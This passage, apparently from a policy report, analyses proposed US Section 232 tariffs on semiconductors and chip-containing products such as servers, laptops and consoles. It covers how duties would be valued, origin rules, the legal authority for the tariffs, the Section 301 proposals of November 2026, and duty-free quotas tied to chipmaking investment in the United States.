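With a chip-content duty, a product's effective rate is the tariff rate multiplied by its chip share. That is 20% for the server, 10% for the laptop and 7.5% for the console. If the duty applies to the full value, the rate is 25% for all three, which more than triples the duty on the console but raises the duty on the server by only a quarter. Even so, the difference on the server is $15,000, or $1.5 million on an order of 100.

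The method also affects where companies would prefer to assemble their products. Suppose the government also taxes loose chips at 25%, and other parts enter duty-free. If the duty on laptops is on full value, a company pays $150 to import the finished laptop, but $60 to import the chips and assemble it in the United States. US assembly saves $90 per laptop, which may or may not cover the higher cost of American labor. With a chip-content duty, the company pays $60 either way.

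A full-value duty therefore rewards American assembly, while a chip-content duty is neutral. Domestic manufacturing of chip derivatives is one of the aims in the White House text of Proclamation 11002, so a full-value duty would fit the policy better. But it would do less to reward companies for using American chips. Unless the rules gave a discount for those chips, the importer of a foreign-assembled laptop would pay $150 wherever its chips came from.

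One possible compromise is to follow the metals rules, which set lower rates for products with less metal. The government could charge 20% on the full value of servers, 10% on laptops and 7.5% on consoles. In this example, that would produce the same duties as the chip-content method, and importers would not have to value any chips. The drawback is that the same rate would apply to a basic laptop and one with an expensive graphics processor.

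### Chips that cross several borders

To decide a product's origin for Section 232 duties, customs finds the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning that it became a new article with a different name, character or use. Bloomberg BNA (2020) cites a 2018 customs ruling that applies this test to Section 232. According to the trade website VentureOutsource, packaging determines the origin of most chips. If that is right, a processor that TSMC makes in Arizona and sends to Taiwan for packaging is legally Taiwanese before an assembler there builds it into a server for an American buyer. A ruling on the particular packaging process would be much better evidence than VentureOutsource's account.

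A duty on a server's full value would also tax a processor inside it that was made in the United States. A duty on chip content alone could exempt that processor, but only if the rules were based on where it was fabricated rather than on the ordinary origin test.

Many simpler chips are also made in the United States and sent abroad for packaging. Intel and Texas Instruments do most of their manufacturing in the United States, Miller writes, and have packaging plants in countries such as Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Tariffs on Chip Imports Would Harm U.S. Manufacturing* (2025) estimates that assembly, packaging and testing account for about 10% of a chip's value. At that rate, a $100 chip would include $10 of work done abroad, but a 25% duty on its full price would be $25. The association represents chipmakers that would pay the tariff, and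 its figure is probably too low for AI processors, which need much more complex packaging. Still, the duty would penalize companies that already do the most valuable part of the work in America.

Importers might get some relief from chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which reduces the duty on certain American goods that return after work abroad. U.S. Customs and Border Protection says the January tariff leaves most of that chapter's rules in place. One of them lets an importer deduct the value of American components when calculating the duty on a product assembled abroad, provided the components left the United States ready for assembly. An unpackaged processor might not meet that condition.

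The government could also offer a discount for chips from American fabs, as it does for American metal. Products made abroad entirely with American metal are taxed at 10% instead of 25% or 50%. But a discount that required every chip to be American would help almost nobody, since a server contains chips from many countries. The administration has already loosened the metals rule for capital equipment, which can get the 10% rate with at least 85% American steel or aluminum by weight, according to Tükenmez (2026), in *US adjusts Section 232 tariffs on steel imports*.

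A server assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese chips is Mexican if the assembly counts as a substantial transformation, and it may then qualify for duty-free treatment under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. That would save importers little, because the ordinary US duty on computers is already zero and the January tariff applies regardless of trade agreements.

Origin could matter much more under the August plan, because officials were considering separate rates for individual countries. Taiwan has already secured favorable treatment under any wider chip tariff, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear whether a Taiwanese processor would keep that treatment inside a server assembled in Mexico. If the rate depended only on where the server came from, assemblers could move final assembly to the country with the lowest rate.

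The metals tariffs deal with this through rules about inputs. British steel products get a lower rate only if the steel was melted and poured in Britain. Such rules take work to write, even for products like steel beams, which have far fewer inputs than servers. Law360's *US Sets Rules For Mexico, Canada Metal Tariff Discount* reports that in October the Commerce Department was still defining how to measure the American content of certain metal goods from Mexico and Canada.

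A company could also pay duty on the same chip twice. Suppose it imports the $240,000 of chips for the server in the table, sends them to Mexico for assembly and brings back the finished server. At 25%, it pays $60,000 on the chips and then $75,000 on the server, for a total of $135,000, or 45% of the server's value. Drawback would normally refund most of the $60,000, but the January tariff does not allow it. If the wider tariff had the same rule, companies would have a strong reason to ship chips directly from Taiwan to Mexico instead of through the United States.

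Two different tariffs could also apply to the same import. Proclamation 11002 prevents this when both are Section 232 duties, so an importer who pays the January tariff on a server does not also pay the metals tariff on its steel case. It does not prevent an importer from also owing duties under Section 301, the law behind Greer's November proposals. Game consoles are most clearly at risk of both, because the August plan might cover them and the November proposals do not exempt them.

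If the $400 console faced a 20% Section 301 duty as well as a 25% chip tariff, and both applied to its full value, the importer would pay $180. If the chip tariff applied only to the chips and the Section 301 duty only to the rest of the console, the importer would pay $86. Troutman Pepper Locke says the old metals rules similarly allowed a separate duty on the non-metal part of a product.

### What customs would have to know

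To charge a duty on the full value of listed products, customs would mostly need each product's classification, price and country of origin, which importers already declare. A narrow list like the one in the January tariff also requires details of the processor, but not its value.

A chip-content duty would require a list of the chips in each product and a value for each chip. If the rate or an exemption depended on where the chips came from, customs would need to know that too. McKinsey's *The effects of tariffs on the semiconductor industry* recommends that companies estimate their exposure in a similar way, by breaking each product into its components, working out how much of each component's cost comes from chips, and finding out where those chips were made. This is reasonable for a planning estimate, but it is much harder to do for every model of every product with documents that would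 survive an audit. The chip values would also change whenever memory prices moved.

Even a single chip can be valued in more than one way. Suppose Nvidia pays its suppliers $8,000 to make a processor and sells it to a server assembler for $30,000. A 25% duty would be $2,000 on the manufacturing cost or $7,500 on the sale price. The sale price seems more natural because it is what the assembler paid, but some companies design chips only for their own products, as Apple does with its laptop processors, so those chips have no sale price.

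Large manufacturers buy many of their chips directly and could probably produce the necessary records, but a small company that imports smart thermostats from a contract manufacturer probably could not. If customs followed its old practice for metals, the small company would pay duty on the full value of every thermostat, while a larger competitor would pay only on the chips.

Miller favors a chip-content duty on Chinese chips alone, because a tariff on loose chips would miss most of them and a tariff on everyone's chips would hurt American manufacturers. An advantage of this approach is that most chips would go untaxed. But importers would still have to trace the chips in their products to find the Chinese ones. These would often be the parts importers know least about, because Chinese fabs mostly make cheaper chips.

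### What the August plan left open

As far as public accounts show, the August plan had not settled any of these choices. Reports such as Yonhap (2026) did not specify whether the duty would apply to a product's full value or only to its chips, and did not mention rules on origin or double taxation.

The administration seems more likely to list products and tax their full value than to tax only the value of the chips they contain. It took the first approach with the January tariff and the polysilicon duty, and in April it stopped measuring the metal content of metal goods after less than a year. It could still decide otherwise, particularly if it wanted to soften the effect on consumer electronics.

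Lutnick's proposed duty-free quota could bring back the measurement problem, even with a duty on a product's full value. Customs would have to decide whether the chips inside a company's finished products count toward its limit. If they do, customs would need to know how many chips are in each laptop. It would also need a rule for how much duty to charge when only half of a laptop's chips fit within the quota.

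## The laws behind the tariffs, and where the plan stands

Trump could put something like the August plan into force by signing a proclamation, without a vote in Congress, a public comment period or, probably, a new investigation. Once the Commerce Department has found a threat to national security, Section 232 leaves the choice of remedy almost entirely to the president. The department made that finding for chips in December 2025.

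### How Section 232 works

An investigation can start at the request of a federal agency or an interested company, or the commerce secretary can open one himself. He must consult the defense secretary, but he holds public hearings only if he thinks they are appropriate. Section 232, whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, sets a deadline for each later step.

| Step | Time allowed | What happened with chips |
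|---|---|---|
| Commerce investigates and reports to the president | 270 days | April 1 to December 22, 2025 (265 days) |
| The president decides whether he agrees and what to do | 90 days from the report | January 14, 2026 (23 days) |
| The president implements the decision | 15 days | January 15, 2026 |
| The president explains his reasons to Congress | 30 days from the decision | Due by February 13, 2026 |
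| Negotiators reach an agreement, if he chose to negotiate | 180 days from the decision | July 13, 2026 |

The law does not define national security. It requires the secretary and the president to consider what the military needs and whether American industry can supply it, as well as unemployment, lost government revenue and the harm foreign competition does to particular industries. An official could use these factors to make a case against almost any large import. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) counts 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995, which produced eight findings of a threat, seven of them about oil. By September 2026 the second Trump administration had opened 13 investigations and announced the results of nine, all of which found a threat.

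A finding does not oblige the president to impose a tariff. In his first term, Trump rejected a finding about uranium. After he imposed tariffs on steel and aluminum in 2018, he exempted some countries, negotiated import quotas with others and raised the rate for still others. The country-by-country rates and quotas in the August plan would therefore have a precedent.

Commerce must publish any part of its report that is not classified or commercially confidential, but the law sets no deadline. In December 2019 Congress ordered the first Trump administration to publish its report on car imports within 30 days, but the report came out in 2021, under President Biden. The chip report apparently remains unpublished, so importers who want to know why Commerce considers a laptop a security risk have only the summary in Proclamation 11002.

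### Does the chip finding reach servers and laptops?

The finding probably supports tariffs on servers, laptops and game consoles. It covers chips, the equipment for making them and "their derivative products", and Section 232 allows the president to adjust imports of an article "and its derivatives". Neither the law nor the proclamation sets a minimum share of chips that a derivative must contain. Commerce never precisely defined the scope of its investigation, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, although it said at the start that it would look at downstream products.

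Tariffs on servers are easy to justify under this finding, because the January tariff already uses it to tax some of them. Tariffs on laptops are harder to justify, but a laptop does little without its chips, and they make up a large share of its cost. The argument for taxing dishwashers would be much weaker.

An importer could make a more technical argument, that Trump can no longer add products because the 90-day and 15-day limits for acting on the chip report ran out early in 2026. To guard against this, Proclamation 11002 describes his decision as a plan of action "with adjustments over time". The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in customs cases, has twice accepted that a president can adjust such a plan after the deadlines. In *Transpacific Steel* (2021) it upheld a higher tariff on Turkish steel that Trump had ordered after the deadlines. In *PrimeSource*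 (2023) it upheld his decision to extend the steel tariff to nails and similar goods nearly two years after he first imposed it.

*PrimeSource* does not settle how broadly "derivative" can be read, because a nail is almost entirely steel, while a laptop contains much more than chips. But the chip investigation covered derivatives and the steel investigation did not, so in that respect Trump would have a stronger legal case for laptops than he had for nails.

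Taxing data centers would raise a different problem. The White House says that imports of AI chips for data centers threaten national security when they do not "contribute to the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". The January exemption is based on the assumption that large American data centers do contribute. To tax their servers, Trump would have to change his mind about that or rely on the broader finding that the country depends too much on foreign chips. That finding looks sufficient, and courts have rarely second-guessed a president's judgment about security, but a challenger could cite the inconsistency.

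International law is a weaker constraint. The United States has promised other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to impose certain tariffs. WTO rules make an exception for "essential security interests", and the US government says its Section 232 tariffs qualify. Several trading partners have brought cases disputing this, but the tariffs have continued.

### The two phases and the April 14 update

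Trump's order is looser than the two-phase plan Lutnick recommended. It says he "may consider" significant tariffs, depending on the "status or resolution" of the talks. The second phase is therefore optional and has no start date, and he could begin it while negotiations continue.

The proclamation required Lutnick and Greer to update Trump on the talks within 90 days, by April 14, 2026. It did not require them to publish the update, and no public version seems to exist. Some talks had already produced results by January. Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists framework agreements with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan that could reduce their exposure to chip tariffs in exchange for investment in the United States.

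These agreements may matter more than the headline rate of any new tariff. Taiwan's cabinet says it has secured a maximum tariff of 15% on chips above a duty-free quota, with no other duties added, according to 聯合新聞網. If Trump announced a 25% chip tariff and honored that deal, chips from Taiwan, the largest foreign source of advanced chips, would face a tariff of at most 15%.

The 180-day limit for negotiations passed on July 13. Under Section 232, a president who chooses to negotiate an agreement restricting trade in the product, and gets none in that time, "shall" take whatever other action he considers necessary or publish his reasons for taking none. It is unclear whether this applies to chips, because the agreements the United States has made mostly exchange investment for lower tariffs, which is not obviously the kind of agreement the law describes. The question matters little, because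 the law leaves the choice of further action to the president either way.

### Polysilicon and robots

In his other Section 232 decisions in 2026, Trump responded to the same kind of finding in different ways. On August 6 he imposed the 15% tariff on polysilicon derivatives and set minimum import prices, including $21 per kilogram for polysilicon and 38 cents per watt for solar modules. Lutnick said the minimum prices were meant to stop Chinese dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, and the tariff was meant to make companies build in America, according to The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026).

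The polysilicon measures took effect on December 4, 120 days after Trump signed them. Under Section 232, the president must implement his decision within 15 days. The administration apparently treats signing the proclamation as enough to meet that deadline, which would leave room for the phase-in period officials were discussing for chips.

On October 28 Trump agreed with Commerce that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he imposed no tariff. He ordered Commerce and Greer's office to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). He can still impose tariffs afterwards.

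In January, Trump ordered both talks on chips and a narrow chip tariff on the same day. He could lawfully follow with a broad tariff, minimum prices, a quota or several more months of negotiation, so the chip finding is of little help in predicting which he will choose.

### The emergency tariffs and their temporary replacement

Section 232 became more important to the administration after it lost a faster way to impose tariffs. Trump had based his 2025 reciprocal tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows the president to "regulate" importation during a national emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this law does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Trump had claimed that the words "regulate" and "importation" gave him the power to tax any product from any country,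 at any rate, for any length of time. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Those words cannot bear such weight" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Invalidates President Trump's Tariffs*, 2026).

The ruling did not affect the January tariff, which was imposed under a different law, Section 232. Like the emergency law, Section 232 does not list tariffs among the president's remedies; it authorizes action to "adjust the imports" of a product. But the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under Section 232 in 1976, and, unlike the emergency law, Section 232 requires an investigation and a finding about a particular product. A challenge to the whole of Section 232 therefore seems unlikely to succeed, though a challenge to an extreme use of it, such as a tariff on everything that contains a chip, would have a better chance.

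Trump replaced the emergency tariffs within days, using Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary surcharge to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026) lists the surcharge as 10% on goods from all countries, with exceptions, from February 24 to July 24. Importers did not owe it on top of Section 232 duties. The exceptions included certain electronics, according to Nation Thailand (2026). The law limits such a surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it, and this one expired.

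The administration then turned to Section 301, which it can apply to almost any product, but it must first investigate the practices of the country that makes it. These tariffs last four years and can be renewed. In July, Greer's agency, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), used Section 301 to impose duties of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 economies that it accused of tolerating forced labor. Importers have challenged those duties in the Court of International Trade, which heard arguments on September 30 and had not ruled by late November.

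### The Section 301 proposal of November 25

In March, USTR opened a second set of Section 301 investigations, into 16 economies whose governments it suspected of encouraging factories to produce more than buyers want. On November 25, USTR (2026) announced that 14 of the 16 had "unreasonable" practices that burden American commerce, and it proposed a tariff on each. It has made no decision on Norway or Mexico. Mexico's omission matters for data centers because the country is one of the two largest suppliers of servers to the United States.

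Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists the rates in USTR's notices, most of which are maximums.

| Economy | Proposed rate | Alternative rate |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Japan, Switzerland | 15% | 20% if USTR finds their commitments unsatisfactory |
| South Korea, Taiwan | 15% | 25% on the same condition |
| Bangladesh | 18% | 20% on the same condition |
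| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | 25% on the same condition |
| China | 20% on most goods | 40% on the same condition |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% with a trade agreement |
| India | 25% | 17% with a trade agreement |
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% with a trade agreement |

Most importers would face a smaller increase than these figures suggest, because the rates generally include the forced-labor duties. Under the interpretation in Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026), a product from Bangladesh already charged 10% would be charged another 8%, for a total of 18%. For the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, the 15% would also include ordinary customs duties. Crowell & Moring is more cautious, noting that the notices contain no formula or worked example.

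USTR wrote a separate notice and separate findings for each economy. In the forced-labor case, it had issued one notice for all 60 economies, and the importers now suing argue that it made no findings about individual countries. The new format looks designed to withstand the same objection.

#### What the proposal does to computers and consoles

Two kinds of exemption apply to every economy except China. One excludes goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs, including semiconductor articles. The other is a list of customs codes that, Mint reports, covers servers, personal computers, smartphones, data storage, chips and most chipmaking equipment. The list does not include game consoles, televisions, printers or headphones.

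This was a relief for data-center builders. In October, CCIA had asked the administration to spare data-center equipment from any Section 301 duties on excess capacity, and the November proposal largely does so. The exemption does not mean Trump has dropped the wider chip tariff, since the notices also exclude goods from several industries, including cars and steel, that are still taxed under Section 232.

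If Trump added consoles to the chip tariff, the first of the two exemptions might exempt a console from Vietnam from the Section 301 duty, so that it would not owe both tariffs. But Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) describes the exemption as covering "existing" Section 232 tariffs, and it is unclear whether it would extend to products that Trump adds later.

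USTR would treat Chinese goods differently, charging up to 20% in general and up to 10% on goods in one annex, and exempting goods in a second. According to Mint, the rate on Chinese technology products would be up to 10%. The notice for China doesn't exclude goods subject to Section 232 tariffs, so an importer could owe both duties. If Trump also imposed a 25% chip tariff on the full value of laptops, the importer of a $600 laptop from China would owe $150 under Section 232 and up to $60 under Section 301, on top of any older duties. An importer of the same laptop from Vietnam would owe only the $150, because personal computers from Vietnam are on the exempt list.

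USTR is also considering a tariff of up to 40% on all Chinese goods if talks with Beijing fail. Wiley Rein notes that this version does not explicitly keep the lower rate or the exemptions. News India Times (2026) reports that a trade truce capping the tariff on China at 20% expires in January.

Written comments and requests to testify are due on January 5, 2027, and the hearing begins on January 25. Mint gives March 11, one year after the investigations began, as the deadline for a final decision. The tariffs would normally start within 30 days of that decision, though USTR can delay them for up to six months in some circumstances.

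### What the new Congress could do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and many of them campaigned against Trump's tariffs. But Section 232's special procedure for canceling a president's decision covers only oil, and even then Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In June 1980, Congress overrode President Carter's veto to cancel an oil import fee.

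To block a chip tariff, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law and then override Trump's veto, which would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. News India Times considers that difficult, partly because some tariffs have support in both parties. Congress could also try the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn certain agency rules, again subject to a veto. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, has concluded that the Section 232 report on copper was not such a rule.

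Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, has promised to use "every tool at my disposal" against the tariffs, according to Marketplace. He could hold hearings and press Commerce to release the chip report. Some members have introduced a bill that would require timely publication of Section 232 reports.

### The plan in early December 2026

Lutnick confirmed in September that he was working on a chip tariff, but the administration has since announced no product list or starting date. No second-phase proclamation, tariff rate or draft text had appeared by early December. In late November Taiwan's cabinet, whose negotiators deal directly with Washington, said the US had not yet announced the broader chip rates.

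A Section 232 tariff could come soon even though there is no draft, because the law requires no public notice at this stage. Trump signed the January tariff one day before it took effect, and he could do the same with the next one. Section 301 does require USTR to publish its proposals and hear objections, so importers of consoles and printers know they have until at least next January.

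## Exemptions tied to chipmaking investment in the United States

Lutnick favors a duty-free quota that would grow with the chip production a company pledges in the United States, but officials have not published a ratio. The only written formula is in a January 2026 agreement with Taiwan, and Washington will probably apply it to South Korea and other countries too, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*.

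The Taiwan formula suits TSMC, which is building a large group of fabs in Arizona. It offers no direct exemption to Nvidia, the cloud companies or the firms that assemble servers, although a wider tariff would heavily tax the hardware they import. These companies would get relief only if chipmakers could pass their quotas on to customers, and the administration has not decided whether to allow that.

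### From "no charge" to a formula

| Date | What a company had to do | What it could import duty-free |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Commit to build during Trump's term, under an auditor's supervision | Its chips, with no stated limit, while building |
| September 2025 | Make chips in the United States, or pledge to | One chip for each chip made in the United States |
| January 2026 (Taiwan only) | Build new US chip capacity | 2.5 times planned capacity, then 1.5 times completed capacity |
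| August 2026 | Pledge US production | A volume based on the pledge, at an unknown ratio |

Caroline Raffetto's *No Chip Tariffs for Firms Building in U.S.* (2025) recounts how Lutnick explained the conditions on Fox Business the day after Trump's "no charge" promise of August 2025. A company would have to file its plan with the Commerce Department and have its auditor oversee construction until it was finished. In return, it could import its chips without a tariff while it was building. Lutnick mentioned no limit on quantity, so a company might have been able to build one small plant and import the rest of its chips without a tariff.

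Evan Swarztrauber of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports chip tariffs, objected to this a month later in the Washington Examiner article *Trump should close all loopholes on semiconductor tariffs*. He thought a test based on commitments would reward companies for announcing investments. He cited Apple, which he accused of repackaging the same investment pledges for three administrations since 2017 without building the factories it had promised Trump. He proposed a "chip for chip" rule, under which a company could import duty-free only as many chips as it made in the United States.

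Later that September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering something similar. Chip companies would have to make as many chips in America as their customers imported, or pay a tariff. But a company that pledged a new fab would get credit for the promised output during construction, so it and its customers could keep importing. The credit was probably unavoidable, because a fab takes years to build. But it revived some of the problem Swarztrauber had complained about, since a company would again get relief for chips it had not yet made.

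Lutnick's remarks of September 2, 2026 added little about the ratio. He pointed to the treatment of imported medicines, where the government gave relief to companies that built in America and, as The Korea Times quotes him, "did MFN". Under most-favored-nation (MFN) pricing, drugmakers agreed to charge Americans no more than patients in other rich countries, and each company negotiated its own terms. If Lutnick handles chips the same way, each large chipmaker could get its own deal instead of a published formula.

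Trump gave a simpler account on December 4, at a groundbreaking for TSMC in Arizona: "when you make your product in America, your tariff rate is zero" (Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*). That is true of any tariff, because tariffs apply only to imports. Lutnick's quota would also exempt some of the company's foreign-made chips.

### The Taiwan formula, worked through

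The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a fact sheet from January 15, 2026, sets out two rules for any future Section 232 tariff on chips:

- A Taiwanese company building new US chip capacity can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free during "the approved construction period". Imports above the quota get a "lower preferential" rate.
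- Once it has completed the project, it can import 1.5 times its new US capacity duty-free.

Commerce gives no figure for the lower rate and mentions it only for the construction period. Taiwan's cabinet says the rate would be at most 15%.

Suppose a Taiwanese company is building a fab that can make 100 units of chips a year, sells 300 units a year in the United States, and currently imports all of them. Each unit is worth $1 million, and the company pays 15% on imports above its quota.

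| Stage | Made in the US | Imported | Duty-free quota | Above quota | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab under construction | 0 | 300 | 250 | 50 | $7.5 million |
| Fab open, imports unchanged | 100 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $22.5 million |
| Fab open, US output replaces imports | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 | $7.5 million |

With no quota and a 25% tariff, the company would pay $75 million on its 300 units.

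When the fab opens, the quota falls by 100 units, the fab's annual capacity. The company can therefore still supply Americans with 250 units duty-free. If its sales stay at 300 and the fab's output replaces some of its imports, its duty does not change. It pays more only if it keeps importing as much as before, perhaps because demand has grown or because it exports what the fab makes.

The changeover could still be expensive, because a new fab usually needs a year or more to reach full output. If this one makes 40 units in its first year, the company has to import 260, of which 110 are above the quota. Its duty that year rises by $9 million to $16.5 million, which would give it a good reason to delay declaring the fab complete. Commerce has not explained what counts as completion or whether the quota would fall in stages.

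The Commerce wording clearly bases the quota on planned capacity, but some news reports give a different formula. The Business Times' *Lutnick warns some South Korean, Taiwanese firms may face 100% chip tariffs* (2026) applies both multiples to a company's "current" capacity. Under that formula, a company building its first American fab would get no quota during construction, because the 2.5 multiple would apply to zero capacity.

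Jacobs writes in *Trump administration considers linking chip tariff exemptions to TSMC's US investment expansion* that existing plants qualify for 1.5 times their current capacity. Commerce, however, refers to "new" capacity and completed "new" projects, which might exclude fabs that were already running when the two sides signed, such as TSMC's first Arizona fab.

### How much would TSMC's quota cover?

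TSMC expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once it finishes the plants it had committed to by August, according to NDTV Profit's summary of Politico. If TSMC's total is 100 units, Arizona would make 30 and the company could import another 45 duty-free, so it could supply the United States with 75 units without paying the tariff. That would probably meet most American demand, since TSMC also has customers elsewhere.

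But much of that capacity is years away. Taiwan's economy ministry projects that the United States will have about 15% of the two countries' combined capacity for the most advanced chips in 2030 and 20% in 2036, according to Hammond-Chambers's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*. If TSMC had the same 15% share and no other fabs counted, its duty-free supply in 2030 would be 37.5 units out of 100. American buyers could easily want more than that. TrendForce's *Trump Reportedly Eyes Broad Chip Tariffs on End Products* (2026) cites Politico's warning that US companies might not get enough tariff-free chips.

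The result depends heavily on when Commerce starts counting a promised fab. If it counted all of TSMC's planned Arizona fabs from the day of the pledge, the company would have its full 75 units immediately. If it counted each fab only from the start of construction, TSMC would accumulate those units slowly. The Taiwan agreement's reference to an approved construction period suggests the stricter rule, but Politico's description of the August plan refers to pledged production, which suggests the looser one.

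The multiple of 1.5 also fits the target Lutnick described to CNBC in January, when he said Washington wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. A company with 40% of its capacity in America could import 1.5 times that amount, or 60%, which is everything it makes elsewhere. The multiple may have come from this target, though the match could be a coincidence. Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said the 40% share would not happen even under the agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

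The quota formula is based on capacity, so spending more money does not automatically enlarge a quota. On December 4 TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, for a total of $365 billion. The part that pays for fabs could earn it a larger quota, though the part for a research center presumably would not.

### What Taiwan has been promised so far

No Taiwanese company is using the quota yet because the tariff it would apply to does not exist. The formula is in a memorandum of understanding, and the trade agreement the two sides signed on February 12 does not mention Section 232, according to the law firm blog International Trade Insights. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says only that the memorandum confirms "preferential treatment" for Taiwan in the chip case.

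On May 28, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the talks for Taiwan, was still asking Washington to clarify the quotas, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). That same day, the US government carried out other parts of the memorandum, capping Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15% and exempting some aircraft components from the metals tariffs. The notice did not cover chips, which the government said were still under consideration (Taipei Times (2026)).

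The two sides have not settled what the quota covers either. Commerce describes an allowance for chips, while Hammond-Chambers describes one for the raw materials and equipment that Taiwanese companies need for their American projects. On December 4 Kung told Taiwan's legislature that suppliers to the chip industry could also be exempt, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. He was negotiating over which ones and hoped to include makers of machine tools and materials. It is unclear how a quota measured in chip capacity would apply to machine tools.

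Taiwan's commitments are also loosely defined. Its companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, but Cheng said the memorandum sets no deadline and leaves the timing to the companies. Taiwan's government is also to provide $250 billion in credit guarantees, which Commerce calls a minimum and Taipei calls a maximum. By December, Taiwan had set up a first round of financing worth $800 million.

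The quota formula depends on each company's own capacity, not on either figure. But Washington could use slow progress as a reason to offer worse terms. The higher alternative rates in USTR's November proposal already work this way.

### South Korea, Japan and country quotas

South Korea has no exemption formula of its own. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it intended to give Korean chips terms no less favorable than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Taiwan is the obvious comparison, but the fact sheet lets the United States decide whether a later agreement covers enough chip trade to qualify.

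In return, South Korea agreed to invest $200 billion in industries including chips, energy and medicines, on top of $150 billion for shipbuilding. The Korean text of the memorandum, *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025), requires South Korea to commit the $200 billion by January 19, 2029, the day before Trump's term ends. Government sources told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington is now seeking chip investment separately from that package. They think such demands could go beyond what the two presidents agreed.

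Japan's government says it obtained a similar assurance in 2025, that any American chip tariff would treat Japan no worse than other countries. Taiwan's officials say that if Washington gives any country a rate below 15%, Taiwan gets it too. A lower rate for one country could therefore reduce the tariff for several of the largest suppliers. It is less clear that these promises would entitle Japan to a duty-free quota, because a quota is not a tariff rate.

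The country quotas under discussion, which would come with guidance for each country's main chipmakers, could conflict with the company quotas. If Samsung earned a quota of 300 units and SK hynix one of 200, but South Korea's limit were 400, someone would have to decide how to cut 100 units from their quotas. Samsung might lose part of its quota because SK hynix had built more in America, which would weaken the incentive to build there. Washington could avoid this by setting each country's limit at the sum of its companies' quotas, but then the country limit would add no further restriction.

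### Nvidia, the cloud companies and the right to transfer a quota

Nvidia runs no fabs, so its own quota under the Taiwan formula is zero however much it spends in the United States. The same is true of AMD and Apple, and of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design some of their AI chips and pay TSMC to make them.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a plan to help the cloud companies. According to Jacobs, TSMC would get an allowance based on its American expansion and could grant exemptions to its US customers. Reuters' *US plans Big Tech carve-out from next chip tariffs, FT reports* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the Commerce Department would provide the exemptions and TSMC's commitments would determine their size. Trump had not signed the plan, and an official told the Financial Times it was in flux.

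Who hands out the exemptions would matter a great deal. A 15% duty on an AI processor with a customs value of $30,000 is $4,500, so exempting 100,000 processors would save $450 million. TSMC could sell the exemptions, give them to its largest customers, or offer them to companies that sign long contracts. Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer and Apple is close behind, while a startup ordering a few thousand chips would have little bargaining power. One official told the Financial Times that the government would watch the program "like hawks" to avoid what might look like a "giveaway" to TSMC.

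If Commerce distributed the exemptions instead, TSMC could not sell them, but officials would choose which American companies paid the tariff. Under either system, a fixed rule, such as giving each customer a share based on its purchases the previous year, would limit favoritism but favor established buyers over new ones.

The exemption would then have to reach whoever owes the duty. For example, TSMC might make a processor for Nvidia, which sells it to Foxconn. Foxconn then builds it into a server in Mexico and imports the server. Foxconn would need proof that the processor fell within TSMC's quota, and customs would need a way to stop another importer from claiming the same unit. Jacobs reports that officials had not decided how to distribute the exemptions or how to verify the production forecasts behind them.

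### Memory makers and server assemblers

At the groundbreaking for a Micron plant in New York in January, Lutnick said that memory makers "can pay a 100 per cent tariff, or they can build in America", The Business Times reported. Micron, an American company, is building fabs in Idaho and New York. Its main competitors, Samsung and SK hynix, make most of their memory in Asia.

Samsung runs one foundry in Texas and is building another, but neither is a memory plant. Samsung could use the quota from these foundries to import Korean memory if Commerce counts all of a company's capacity together, but not if memory imports require US memory production.

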